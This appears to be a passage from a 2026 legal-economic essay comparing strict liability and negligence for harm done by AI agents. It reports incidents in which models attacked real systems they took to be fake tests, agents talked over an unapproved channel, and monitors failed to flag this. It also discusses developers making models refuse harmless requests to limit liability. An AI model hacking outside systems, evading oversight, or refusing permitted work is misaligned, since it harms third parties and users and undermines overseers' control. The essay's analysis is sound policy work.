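The percentages in the table come from an automated tester that actively tries to provoke misconduct, so they are not accident rates. Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions come up in real use. The company considers this behaviour unlikely when customers use its models normally, and its tests suggest that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

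The evidence therefore better supports the view that precautions reduce misbehaviour to some minimum above zero than the view that they have no effect. It is much less clear that this minimum will stay at its current level. Anthropic calls training extremely powerful models to be reliably aligned an unsolved problem, and expects models to become harder to test as they improve. Weil's 2024 claim was about future systems of that kind. The 2026 results don't refute it, but they do count against applying it to today's systems.

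Training gives developers the least control over unexpected failures, because they cannot design an exercise for a failure they have not imagined. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Isolating an agent from the outside world doesn't depend on that kind of foresight, so it would have stopped the 2026 incidents whatever their cause. But isolation is easy to impose only in testing. A customer who hires an agent to book travel or repair a live database needs it to reach the outside world, and an agent with no access is safe mainly because it does so little. The amount of misbehaviour that precautions cannot prevent is therefore probably higher for AI in actual use than the ease of preventing the 2026 incidents would suggest. If so, strict liability would work partly by making developers take more care and partly by charging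 them for the harm that care cannot prevent.

### Why the remaining risk is hard to measure

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic's staff ran their usual alignment tests, which gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Part of the reason is that tests can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs, a test of 150 runs will find none about one time in twenty. In the $2 task example, one task in 100,000 ended in an accident. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was no higher than that, a developer would need about 300,000 test runs without an accident, all representative of real use. Some harms serious enough to be worth preventing may be even rarer.

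Tests also differ from real use in a way that models can detect. In every run of the simulated hacking exercise in which a Claude model did severe harm, the model correctly described the situation as fake in some way in its written reasoning. Such a test can't show what the same model would do with a real target. In the actual Mythos 5 incident, the model again described the situation as fake, but it was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's conduct hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model stopped during its own incident as soon as it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that moment, most of the new runs continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

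Misbehaviour is easier to check for afterwards than to predict. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work, mostly from training and testing, and found no other case as serious. An earlier, much narrower search had missed one of the four incidents. A monitor designed to review such records would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, flagging only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, catch this behaviour reliably. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to investigate all four cases independently.

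Searching a model's records and finding no misbehaviour is reassuring, but it doesn't measure the danger to strangers. Most of those records come from settings where the model could not have reached a stranger's systems, so developers can learn little from them about what would happen if it could. Developers can find out which of two precautions works better much more easily than how much risk is left.

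### Is a malfunction evidence of negligence?

Ramakrishnan and Weil draw nearly opposite conclusions from a serious failure. If a model encourages a user to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan regards the malfunction as "a powerful (if not conclusive) indication of negligence", because the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. He would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, as courts sometimes do under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), or require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care.

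The strength of that inference depends on how far care reduces the risk. Suppose one developer in ten is careless and all developers run the same number of tasks. If care makes no difference, careless developers cause 10 per cent of accidents, and the court learns nothing about a developer from an accident. If care cuts the risk by a factor of 2.5, about the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the hacking exercise, careless developers cause 22 per cent of accidents. If it cuts the risk by a factor of 100, as OpenAI's customer safeguards did in its preliminary tests, they cause 92 per cent. Ramakrishnan's inference is therefore strong where precautions work very well, but fails completely in the cases Weil describes.

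The incidents of 2026 mostly support Ramakrishnan. Each one that OpenAI and Anthropic examined closely had an identifiable lapse behind it, such as an open connection or an alert that staff did not act on. But investigators who know how an accident happened will usually find something that would have prevented it, so a court would have to ask whether a reasonable developer would have thought of it beforehand. Someone other than the developer may also be responsible for the lapse. The same outside company built all four of Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

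Ramakrishnan adds that he found no lawsuit over dangerous model behaviour in which the developer argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead claimed that they took reasonable precautions. This is weak evidence that developers can prevent misbehaviour, because by his own account the argument would be disastrous for them. A company that released a model believing it could not control the danger would risk punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish reckless conduct.

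His rule would also bring negligence closer to strict liability, as he acknowledges. In the version of the example with the monitoring tool, every developer takes due care and 37 or 38 accidents still happen each year. If those accidents looked like egregious malfunctions and juries inferred carelessness from each one, the juries would be wrong every time, and careful developers would pay for residual harm that negligence is supposed to spare them from paying for. Developers could avoid this by proving they had been careful. That would be easiest for a company with good records of precautions that other developers also use, and hardest where experts disagree about which precautions work.

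## Which decisions about AI would the added cost change?

A driver's activity level is the number of trips made in a year, while an AI developer's depends on whether it trains another model, how much it uses the model in its own work, and whether it releases it. After a release, the developer and its customers together determine how many tasks the model carries out, what kinds of task, and how much access and independence it has. Strict liability makes each of these decisions more expensive, but only by the damages that the decision itself adds.

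### What a court would call care

| Decision | How a court applying negligence would probably see it | What strict liability adds to its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training another model | Activity, apart from how the developer isolates and watches the model | Expected harm during training and testing, even if the model never goes on sale |
| Using a model inside the company | Activity, apart from which systems the model can reach | Expected harm of each internal run, with no customer to share the bill |
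| Releasing a model | Disputed | Expected harm from outside use |
| Number of tasks | Activity | Expected harm of each further task |
| Kinds of task | Care if a kind is plainly dangerous, otherwise activity | Higher damages for riskier kinds |
| Permissions and autonomy | Mostly care | Extra harm from wider access or less supervision |

Courts can ordinarily judge the cases in the last two rows. If an agent deletes a company's records, a judge can ask whether it needed the power to delete, or whether a person should have approved the command. A developer that let agents probe live systems at will would also look careless. On Gilles's account, negligence law already regulates activity through rules against particular uses like this. But a court is unlikely to find fault with bookkeeping by agents merely because it goes wrong slightly more often than translation does.

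Lawyers disagree about whether releasing an AI model can itself be negligent. Weil thinks it cannot be if the developer takes adequate care. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can equally be described as careless, and he finds that description more natural. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company's duty of care extends from warning patients to withdrawing a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. The cricket club won because the risk was very small. Courts sometimes dismiss such claims because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms. Ramakrishnan thinks those norms protect a driver who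 takes the scenic route, but not a company that releases an AI system knowing it may be dangerous.

He is probably right that courts could judge a release, but judging it as a whole controls scale only crudely. In the example of the $2 task, buyers under negligence gain twice what strangers lose. A jury should find the release reasonable, so developers would pay nothing, although 2 million of the tasks cost more than they are worth. If the expected harm were $5 a task, strangers would lose more than buyers gain, and the jury should find the release negligent. Developers would then pay for every accident, as they would under strict liability. Negligence would therefore add nothing to the price until the trade as a whole did more harm than good, and would then add the full expected harm.

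### Harm from each task and harm from each model

The $2 charge affects the number of tasks because each task carries its own risk of an accident. Some harm doesn't depend on customers' use. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach mainly to a research model that it used only internally. Higher prices for customers' tasks would not have made that breach less likely. Damages for it would affect the decision to train and test such models.

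Suppose a model carries an expected harm of $12m a year however little anyone uses it, because a single copy could escape its isolated environment. Strict liability then adds a fixed yearly cost to having the model, much like the fixed damages per developer in Polinsky's version of the example. A developer that would earn $50m a year from the model after other costs still builds it and sells as many tasks as it would without liability, but one that would earn only $10m does not build it.

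The second decision may be a mistake. If customers would have gained $8m on top of what they paid, the model was worth $18m a year and did $12m of harm. A developer compares the added cost with its own earnings, which are usually less than the total benefit. The added cost also weighs most on models with few users, since $12m is 12 cents a task over 100 million tasks but $12 a task over 1 million. A specialised model for a small profession could be withdrawn while an equally dangerous general one stayed on sale.

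If the harm comes from training runs, the developer pays the added cost for each run. A company that trains six experimental models to sell one would pay for all six, and could pay less by training fewer. The breaches of 2026 fall between the two cases. They happened during testing, so the danger grew with the number of test runs and had little to do with the number of customers.

### Harm that rises faster than use

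Harm may also grow faster than use. Daughety and Reinganum (2013), in *Cumulative Harm, Products Liability, and Bilateral Care*, call this *cumulative harm*. Their examples include painkillers, whose side effects become more likely and more severe with the dose, and mercury from fish, which builds up in the body. AI agents might fit the pattern, though this is a conjecture. Sharing what they find, as OpenAI's agents did on their unapproved channel, might make them more dangerous. Ten agents make 45 pairs that could exchange information, and twenty make 190. If the danger were proportional to the number of pairs, doubling the agents would roughly quadruple it.

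Daughety and Reinganum make expected harm proportional to the square of use. In the running example, let harm in millions of dollars be q²/3, where q is again the number of tasks in millions. At 6 million tasks the harm is $12m, or $2 a task, as before. But one more task now adds $4 of harm, twice the average, because it also makes all the other tasks more dangerous.

Strict liability still leads to a price of $4 and 6 million tasks if many small developers share the damages in proportion to the tasks they run. One more task then adds $4 of harm, but the developer that runs it pays only the average harm of $2, and its competitors pay the other $2 through slightly higher damages. This charge is too small to reduce output to the best level, which is 4.8 million tasks. At that level, the price of $5.20 equals the cost of production plus the harm that the last task adds. Net welfare is $10.7m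 under negligence, $18m under strict liability and $19.2m at the best output, so strict liability achieves most of the possible gain. A single developer that ran every task would pay the whole $4, though it would probably also use its market power to raise the price further.

When harm is cumulative, the best level of care also depends on the scale of activity, unlike in Shavell's model. The monitoring tool that costs $0.50 a task and halves the risk is now worth using only if developers together run more than 3 million tasks a year. Below that, the average harm is less than $1 a task, so the tool saves less than it costs. A court deciding whether a developer was careless for not using it would need to know how many tasks the whole industry runs.

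Economists have studied cumulative harm mostly where the victims are the firm's own customers. Daughety and Reinganum (2014), in *Cumulative Harm and Resilient Liability Rules for Product Markets*, found that strict liability leads a firm with market power to take the best level of care for whatever amount it sells. Under negligence, customers who expect no compensation reduce what they will pay by the harm that the last unit adds, which is more than the average harm the firm would pay in damages. The firm therefore deliberately falls below the standard of care so that it will be liable.

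That result may not hold for AI systems that harm third parties. *Firm Liability When Third Parties and Consumers Incur Cumulative Harm* (Friehe, Langlais and Schulte, 2021) showed that strict liability may become worse than negligence and no liability if harm to third parties is large enough. Strict liability still does much better than negligence in the competitive example above, where care plays no part, but cumulative harm weakens the general case for it.

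### How the charge reaches users

In the example, each task's price equalled its cost plus its expected harm. AI companies charge in other ways, and how they charge determines which decisions the price can affect.

Many developers sell access by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Suppose the average task uses 100,000 tokens, and the developer recovers an added cost of $2 a task by raising the price of each token. A customer who has a model summarise long documents, using 500,000 tokens, then pays an extra $10 for a job that is very unlikely to harm a third party. A customer whose agent deletes files with a short command, using 10,000 tokens, pays an extra 20 cents. The higher price reduces the total number of tasks, but the extra charge for a task depends more on its length than on its danger.

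With a flat monthly subscription, users pay nothing extra for each additional task, but the developer pays $2 in expected damages. If the average subscriber runs 20 tasks a month, in a competitive market the subscription would rise by $40. The people most likely to cancel are those who run only two or three tasks, and those who stay have no reason to run fewer. To limit use, the developer could set a monthly cap or charge separately for agents that act on outside systems.

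A developer can't recover the added cost by raising the price of a free service. It hopes to earn something from users later, for instance when some of them subscribe, and it will withdraw any free task that costs more than that. A free chatbot that only answers questions would probably survive because it carries little risk to strangers. Free agents that can send messages or change files would be among the first services withdrawn.

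When a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model and run it. The developer isn't paid for each task and cannot limit the number of copies. If it were strictly liable for what the copies do, its one decision would be whether to publish, and it would have to weigh the expected harm from all future copies against what it gains from publishing. Once the weights are out, charging the developer further damages would not affect how much people use the model, though making the people who run the copies liable could.

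Contracts can move the added cost from developers to customers. According to Dickinson Wright, one large provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Someone who never signed the contract can still sue the developer, but the developer might use terms like these to recover the damages from its customer. In the example, the task would then cost the customer $2 plus another $2 in expected damages. A customer who understands the risk and can pay would run as many tasks as if the developer had charged $4.

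The added cost does not fall on everyone who decides to use AI. Dickinson Wright describes a chain that includes the developer, the vendor that packages the agent, the business that runs it, and the employee who puts it to use, sometimes without the IT or legal department knowing. The employee pays neither the price nor the damages, so the added cost affects their choices only if the employer supervises them.

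### Should the customer or the developer pay?

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, ask who should pay when someone using a product, such as a gun, car or lawnmower, injures a third person. In their model, manufacturers compete, and both the manufacturer and the customer can reduce the risk.

Hay and Spier find that customers alone should be liable if they can pay for all the harm they cause. Customers will then use the product carefully, buy the right amount of it, and pay more for worthwhile safety features, because these reduce the damages they expect to owe. A contract that makes a large, well-informed company responsible for the agents it runs might therefore be efficient. Even if the developer has no precautions left to take, the company can still limit which systems the agent can reach.

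The result changes if customers cannot pay for the whole loss. Suppose an accident causes a loss of $200,000, but each customer has only $50,000. With one accident in 100,000 tasks, each customer expects to pay 50 cents a task instead of $2. If customers alone were liable, they would treat a task as costing $2.50 and run 7.5 million tasks. Hay and Spier propose that customers pay what they can and the manufacturer pays the rest. The developer would then owe $150,000 for each accident and charge $3.50 a task. Customers would still expect to pay 50 cents a task themselves, so the full cost would be $4 and they would run 6 million tasks.

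Customers in that position would still take too little care, because they can lose only $50,000. But the developer would have the right incentive to build in safety features, and the AI would be used for the right number of tasks. Hay and Spier assume that victims collect automatically and note that the rule is worth having only if the shortfall is large enough to justify the extra litigation.

They leave open how far along the supply chain liability should go. Timothy McVeigh used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. Should the suppliers of all three have been liable? An AI agent may similarly combine one company's model with other companies' software and servers, any of which could be necessary for the harm it causes.

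### One price for safe and dangerous uses

Making the manufacturer pay the shortfall works well as long as customers are equally dangerous. Hay and Spier give an example in which they are not. A product costs $10 to make, and none of its customers can pay damages. Ninety-nine customers in a hundred do no harm with it and value it at $12.99. The remaining one does $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. Everyone should buy the product, since even the dangerous customer values it at a cent more than the combined cost of making it and the harm.

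With no manufacturer liability, the price is $10 and all hundred people buy, for a total gain of $296.02. If the manufacturer is liable for the harm, it expects to pay $3 per customer on average and has to charge $13. The harmless customers will pay a cent less than that, so they stop buying. The manufacturer then sells only to dangerous customers, the price rises to $310, and the total gain falls to one cent.

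Hay and Spier chose these numbers to make the effect as stark as possible. In general, the best single price reflects the harm done by the customers who would leave if the price rose slightly, whereas damages reflect the average customer's harm. If dangerous customers are more sensitive to price than safe ones, the charge is too low but still better than none. If safe customers are more sensitive, the charge is too high and can be worse than none.

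AI may often be in the second situation. Someone who uses an agent to run a live database probably gains a lot from it and gives it broad access, while someone who uses a model to tidy meeting notes could easily do without it. The subscription example has the same problem, because light users leave and the average risk among those who remain rises.

But Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers cannot tell their customers apart. A gun maker knows little about what a buyer will do, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can see each task and the agent's permissions. It could charge more for agents that can change other people's systems. In the earlier example with two kinds of task, whose expected harms were $1 and $3, a single price of $4 would give the same result as the $2 tax. A developer that could tell the tasks apart would charge $3 for the safer kind. Anyone still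 charging $4 would lose those customers and have to charge $5 for the rest. Competition therefore pushes towards separate prices wherever developers can easily observe the risk. Developers cannot price this way if only the customer knows how dangerous the task is, or if they have promised not to look.

Customers who can pay for their own accidents do not want to pay a price that also covers other customers' unpaid damages. Hay and Spier find that competing manufacturers attract them with a product that has more safety features than are worth having, which customers who cannot pay for their accidents would not buy. In AI, large companies might end up paying a premium for agents that ask for confirmation too often.

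### What potential victims do

Companies whose systems an agent might damage also make decisions that affect the risk. Suppose a company's customer database has a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by someone else's agent, at a loss of $200,000, so its expected loss is $2,000 a year. An offline backup costs $500 a year and would cut the loss to $20,000, which lowers the expected loss to $200. Under a negligence rule, the company bears its own losses if the developer was careful, so it buys the backup. Under strict liability, if the company is certain to be fully compensated, it saves the $500 by going without the backup, and the total expected cost is $2,000 a year instead of $700.

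Courts can correct this with a defence of *contributory negligence*, under which a victim who did not take reasonable care recovers nothing. The company would then buy the backup, and the developer would pay for the $20,000 loss that remains. Daughety and Reinganum show that the defence also works for cumulative harm, although the victims in their model are customers, not strangers. The defence does require the court to decide what reasonable care by the victim would have been, the kind of inquiry that strict liability otherwise avoids.

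The defence doesn't stop victims from doing too much of an activity that exposes them to harm. Suppose the company considers connecting a second database to the internet. The connection would be worth $150 a year to it after paying for a backup, but even with the backup, the expected loss is $200 a year. If the company is always compensated, it will connect the database, at a net loss to society of $50 a year. Most strangers' activities are more ordinary, such as keeping a website, and few people would expand them to collect damages. Victims also rarely recover everything they lose, so they still have some reason to protect themselves.

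*Sharing Residual Liability* examines whether the two sides should split losses that neither could have prevented with reasonable care. If the developer paid half, the company would bear the other half of its expected loss. It would buy the backup even without any defence, because the backup would reduce its share from $1,000 to $100. It would still connect the second database, since its share of the remaining risk would be $100 and the benefit $150. Developers would face a charge of $1 a task instead of $2 and run too many tasks. Both sides would have some incentive to limit what they do, but not enough. Splitting these losses need not make anyone less careful, as long as a negligent party still pays in full.

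The paper finds that most of the loss should fall on whoever adds more risk, and on whoever loses less by cutting back. Splitting the loss is most attractive when the party that adds more risk also loses more by cutting back, as when a truck is both more dangerous and more useful than the car it hits. It is less attractive when two activities are dangerous mainly in combination. The paper's example is pedestrians and cyclists on a trail, where discouraging one group may be better than slightly reducing both. Agents and exposed databases are probably like this, since an agent can't destroy a database it can't reach.

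If the victims are strangers, liability should discourage the use of agents, since taking hospitals and shops offline would cost far more than giving up the least valuable agent tasks. Sharing the loss makes more sense when the victim is a company that invites agents in, for instance by opening its ordering system to them to win their business. Such a company benefits from the agents and can choose how many to admit.

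Shavell showed that the developer and the victim would both have the right incentives only if each bore the entire loss. The developer would then have to pay the damages to someone other than the victim. *Sharing Residual Liability* dismisses this arrangement as impractical because people would think it unfair, and because victims who could not expect compensation would have no reason to sue.

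## Would strict liability cut AI use that is worth its risks?

When strict liability raised the price of an agent's task from $2 to $4 in the basic example, buyers gave up 2 million tasks, none of which was worth what it cost. Weil expects the same of AI in general, and wrote in his 2024 commentary that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. He was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), who warned in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that strict liability could discourage developers from doing things that bring other people more good than harm.

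Weil (2024), in *Your AI Breaks It?*, predicted that if the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, developers will keep releasing it at roughly the same pace and pass the damages on in higher prices. They would slow down only once expected damages approached the benefits, which is when he thinks society should want them to. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, compared AI liability with making steel and electricity producers pay for their pollution even though their products are useful.

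This is right about each task, but it could mislead readers about how much total use would fall. Under negligence, buyers in the example gain $32m a year, twice the $16m that strangers lose. Strict liability still ends a quarter of the tasks, because many are worth only a little more than they cost to produce. Ending them is an improvement if buyers receive all the benefits, which Weil's critics doubt.

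### Benefits that nobody pays for

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its AI does, although other people get some of the benefits for free. For example, if an agent finds a flaw in a free program, everyone who runs the program is safer, but only the customer who set the task has paid. He thinks such external benefits are especially likely with foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's AI systems, and he compares these models to computers and the internet.

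Suppose each task in the example also brings $3 of benefit to people who don't pay for it. A task costs $4, including the harm, so it is worth running if the buyer values it at $1 or more. Net welfare is highest, at $40.5m, when people buy 9 million tasks. Under negligence, they buy 8 million and net welfare is $40m. Under strict liability, they buy 6 million and it is $36m. The 2 million tasks that strict liability prevents would have been worth $6m to buyers and $6m to others, against $8m in production costs and harm.

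| External benefit per task | Best number of tasks | Net welfare at best number | Net welfare under negligence | Net welfare under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6m | $18.0m | $16m | $18m |
| $1 | 7m | $24.5m | $24m | $24m |
| $2 | 8m | $32.0m | $32m | $30m |
| $3 | 9m | $40.5m | $40m | $36m |

The two rules tie when the external benefit is half the expected harm. Below that, strict liability is better, and above it negligence is.

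Weil accepts that external benefits could justify sparing developers some of the cost of harm if making them pay would reduce the benefits to others by more than it reduces the risk to others, and if the government has no more precise way to reward those benefits. The first condition is slightly too demanding because it leaves out buyers' losses. With an external benefit of $1.50 a task, strict liability reduces benefits to others by $3m and harm to others by $4m, so Weil would keep it. But buyers also lose $2m, because the abandoned tasks were worth that much more to them than they cost to produce. Net welfare falls from $28m to $27m.

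Hylton, in *Duty in Tort Law*, built a general theory of liability on the same comparison of external costs and benefits. He argued that the usual case for strict liability, that some risk remains even with due care, would apply to every activity. He thinks strict liability suits activities whose external costs greatly exceed their external benefits, and negligence suits those where the two are roughly equal. Someone who keeps a lion in the back garden is strictly liable even if the cage is impenetrable, whereas some courts apply negligence to zoos, which benefit the public much more.

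Where external benefits are much larger than external costs, Hylton would remove even the duty to take care. This works as a subsidy because it saves people the cost of precautions. It would not help the developers in the example, who already spend nothing on precautions because none work.

Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, adds that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on whether people impose similar risks on each other. Businesses might do so if nearly all of them ran agents that occasionally damaged other businesses. Negligence would then be fairer, but that would not by itself correct the number of tasks. Each business would still pay only $2 for one more task, whatever other companies' agents did to it, so it would run too many, just as motorists who delay each other in traffic drive too much.

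Neither Weil nor Ramakrishnan rests his case on an estimate of AI's external benefits, which probably differ enormously between tasks. An agent that disputes a phone bill does little for anyone but the customer, while one that helps to develop a vaccine could benefit millions of people. AI may also cause external harms that no court would make a developer pay for. Weil mentions election interference, and also that a developer who publishes a model helps its rivals catch up, which pushes the leading companies to release their own systems too hastily. These harms offset some of the unpaid benefits, which weakens the objection.

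### Ramakrishnan's cases

Ramakrishnan describes several cases in which a general rule of strict liability would make a model's original developer pay. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet. In another, a tool that speeds up email lets a criminal send malicious software to many more people. In a third, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept this rule, and he thinks the threat of liability would discourage developers from making such uses possible. Foundation models can do so many things that their developers cannot foresee every misuse, which also makes the risk hard to insure.

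The thief and the email criminal intended the harm, so strict liability for misbehaviour would not cover it.

Ramakrishnan's example of a medical chatbot is closer to misbehaviour. The chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies. He thinks the developer might reasonably have to pay without proof of fault if the chatbot had plainly invented its facts. But he argues that if developers also had to pay for every reasonable mistake, they would be much less willing to offer an immensely important service.

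But most of the people who gain from better diagnosis are patients. If they pay for each consultation and understand the risk, strict liability raises the price only by the expected harm they would otherwise have taken into account, so use stays the same. The same is true for a customer who buys a water heater that might burst. The objection is stronger for a free chatbot, where the developer would pay for the mistakes and earn little from the correct answers.

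Ramakrishnan also expects strict liability to affect which markets developers enter. Many users of consumer chatbots have mental-health problems, so a developer might prefer business customers who are just as profitable and less likely to lead to lawsuits. But if the harm to consumers is greater, serving them should cost more. The shift is a mistake only if consumer chatbots bring more benefits that developers aren't paid for than business services do, or if damages exceed the harm.

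He accepts that strict liability for egregious malfunctions would largely avoid his objection if the law defined them carefully, because he sees such malfunctions as strong evidence of negligence. That reasoning fails if no precaution could have prevented the malfunction. A careful developer would then pay for all the harm while others enjoyed some of the benefits for free, which is what he objects to.

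### Paying for the benefits directly

Weil proposes subsidising the external benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes. He notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, and he regards excusing developers from paying for harm as a badly targeted one. Ramakrishnan quotes Shavell, who similarly argued in 2018 that the right response to external benefits is, in principle, strict liability combined with a subsidy.

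The example supports this if the subsidy is set accurately. With strict liability and a subsidy of $3 a task, the price is $1, people buy 9 million tasks and net welfare reaches its maximum of $40.5m. Negligence is in effect also a subsidy, of $2 a task, but the strangers whom agents happen to harm pay for it. An explicit subsidy spreads the cost across taxpayers, which seems fairer.

However, the government would need to know the external benefit fairly precisely, because strict liability does better than negligence in this case only if the subsidy is between $2 and $4. The full subsidy also costs $27m a year, and the taxes that fund it discourage some work and spending. Strict liability with the subsidy gains at most $0.5m over negligence without one, so negligence is better if the lost work and spending cost the economy more than about 2 cents per dollar raised.

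The subsidy would also have to rise with the number of tasks. A grant or prize would not make each additional task cheaper to provide, so the price would stay at $4 and buyers would still choose 6 million tasks. It could help a developer cover the fixed cost of training a model that would otherwise not be worth building, but it would not restore the worthwhile tasks lost to the higher price.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run an accurate scheme for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He also argues that a general subsidy for AI would not change how models behave. If a developer must pay for any harm, it has a reason to make its model refuse a request for code that could hurt someone but almost certainly won't. A general subsidy would not remove that reason, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model refused.

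His other example is a question about the safe dose of a common medicine. Suppose a full answer is worth 10 cents to the person asking and adds 1 cent of expected harm. A developer that charges a monthly subscription earns nothing extra from that answer, but under strict liability the answer costs it 1 cent. It will therefore tend to make the model refuse, unless it expects to lose subscribers as a result. Under a negligence rule, the developer would have to pay only for harm caused by its negligence. Giving a justified answer is not negligent, so the developer would have no reason to refuse.

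Subsidies are more practical for uses that a public body can identify and check. A government could pay for agents to search free software for flaws, and pay more for the most important tasks, but it could hardly pay for each helpful sentence in a private conversation. Ramakrishnan thinks that until a sufficiently targeted subsidy scheme exists, courts have good reason not to impose strict liability on activities with large external benefits.

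### Would courts count the benefits?

Under negligence, courts may weigh a risk against the social value of the defendant's conduct, including its benefits to people other than the buyers. Suppose again that each task brings others $3 of benefit, but that the expected harm is $5 a task. Under negligence, the 8 million tasks would give buyers $32m and other people $24m, and cost strangers $40m. A jury would find the release unreasonable if it counted only the buyers' benefit, but reasonable if it counted everyone's. In the second case net welfare would be $16m, compared with $13.5m under strict liability.

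Weil doubts that courts consider so much. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, he says, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* similarly finds that negligence does not reliably govern how much of a risky activity people do or which way of doing it they choose. Weil expects a court in an AI case to ask only whether the developer used well-established safety methods.

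Ramakrishnan thinks courts can judge the decision to release a model as well as how it is released. He points out that jury instructions are broad. California's standard instructions tell jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, and do not distinguish care from activity. If a model encouraged a child to kill himself or stole someone's property, he does not expect a jury to be impressed by the argument that nobody could have predicted or prevented it.

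Ramakrishnan's predictions about juries are in tension with his argument about external benefits. If juries hold developers liable whenever an unpreventable malfunction is shocking enough, developers will pay for much the same harm as under strict liability and give up the same worthwhile uses. Negligence protects external benefits only if juries sometimes find that a release was reasonable even though it led to a terrible accident. His partial answer is that judges can dismiss weak claims early, or rule that the developer owed no duty in a whole class of cases. Those rulings would protect useful services but leave some victims without compensation.

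A negligence rule can also hold back worthwhile activity directly, if a firm stays small to avoid an expensive precaution, as David Gilo and Ehud Guttel argue in *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*. Suppose a developer earns $2 on each task and could run up to 1.4 million tasks a year. Each task carries $1 of expected harm, all of which an isolation system costing $1m a year would prevent. The system is worth buying only above 1 million tasks. If the developer stays just below that, it can skip the system without facing liability and earn almost $2m. If it grows to 1.4 million tasks, it has to buy the system and earns only $1.8m.

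The developer therefore stays small, and strangers bear almost $1m of harm. Under strict liability, staying small would leave it with only $1m, so it would buy the system and grow. *Liability for Insufficient Risks* (2008) suggests that regulators could require minimum levels of activity to stop developers from staying small. In *Another Theory of Insufficient Activity Levels*, Grady agrees that negligence tends to produce too little activity but disagrees about the cause. Negligence has this effect only if some precaution works. If none does, courts have nothing to require, so developers have no reason to stay small to avoid a requirement.

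### Developers with market power

So far, competition has kept the price at cost. If one company sells all the tasks instead, the result changes, even in the version of the example with no external benefits. Under negligence, the company earns most by charging $6 per task and selling 4 million, fewer than the best number of 6 million. Under strict liability, it charges $7 and sells 3 million, and net welfare falls from $16m to $13.5m.

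If the expected harm were $4 a task, the best number of tasks would be 4 million, which happens to be the number the monopolist would choose under negligence. Strict liability is the better rule only when the expected harm exceeds about $5.30 a task.

AI is not a monopoly, but Ramakrishnan describes its frontier as dominated by a handful of companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In a standard model of competition between a few firms, each firm decides how many tasks to run, assuming the others will not change their numbers. Five identical developers would together run about 6.7 million tasks under negligence and 5 million under strict liability. Net welfare would be slightly higher under negligence, at $17.8m compared with $17.5m. It would be equal under the two rules with six developers, and higher under strict liability with more than six.

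Real competition could easily be stronger than this. Developers may cut prices to win customers, and when a developer publishes its model's weights, any company with enough computing power can run the model and sell tasks close to cost. Market power is therefore a reason to be less confident in strict liability, but probably a weaker one than large external benefits.

### Work that people would otherwise do

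People also make mistakes that harm strangers, so charging only for harm done by AI can increase total harm. Suppose a careful person doing the same work causes an expected harm of $3 a task, which strangers bear because people are liable only for negligence. If strict liability applies to AI alone, agents stop doing 2 million tasks. If people do them instead, the harm from those tasks rises from $4m to $6m.

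Agents spare strangers $3 of harm per task, an external benefit, so net welfare falls by the same $4m as before. But some of the 2 million tasks might not be done at all, and total harm rises only if people take over more than two-thirds of them.

Making people strictly liable as well would solve the problem. Human work would then cost $3 more per task, so buyers would be willing to pay $3 more to have an agent do it. They would choose 9 million agent tasks at a price of $4, which is the best number. But extending strict liability to people would be a large change in the law just to regulate AI. A more modest approach is to hold developers liable only for conduct that would be wrongful in a person. Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, does this when neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. A developer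 would then pay for an agent's theft, but not for an accident that a careful person might also have caused.

How much human-caused harm AI would replace depends on the kind of work. Ramakrishnan thinks that releasing very capable medical models would probably be good for society, and doctors do misdiagnose patients. The comparison is much less favourable to AI for the misbehaviour of 2026. People hired to test a company's software rarely break into another company's servers to find the answers, so replacing them with agents prevents very little harm of this kind to third parties.

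### Does innovation follow low liability?

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that innovative technologies in America have very often had limited liability, citing waivers for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and cell phone towers. Software companies have mostly avoided lawsuits by disclaiming responsibility in their contracts. Since software has been the main driver of American growth for at least two decades, he fears that tort liability could halt that growth.

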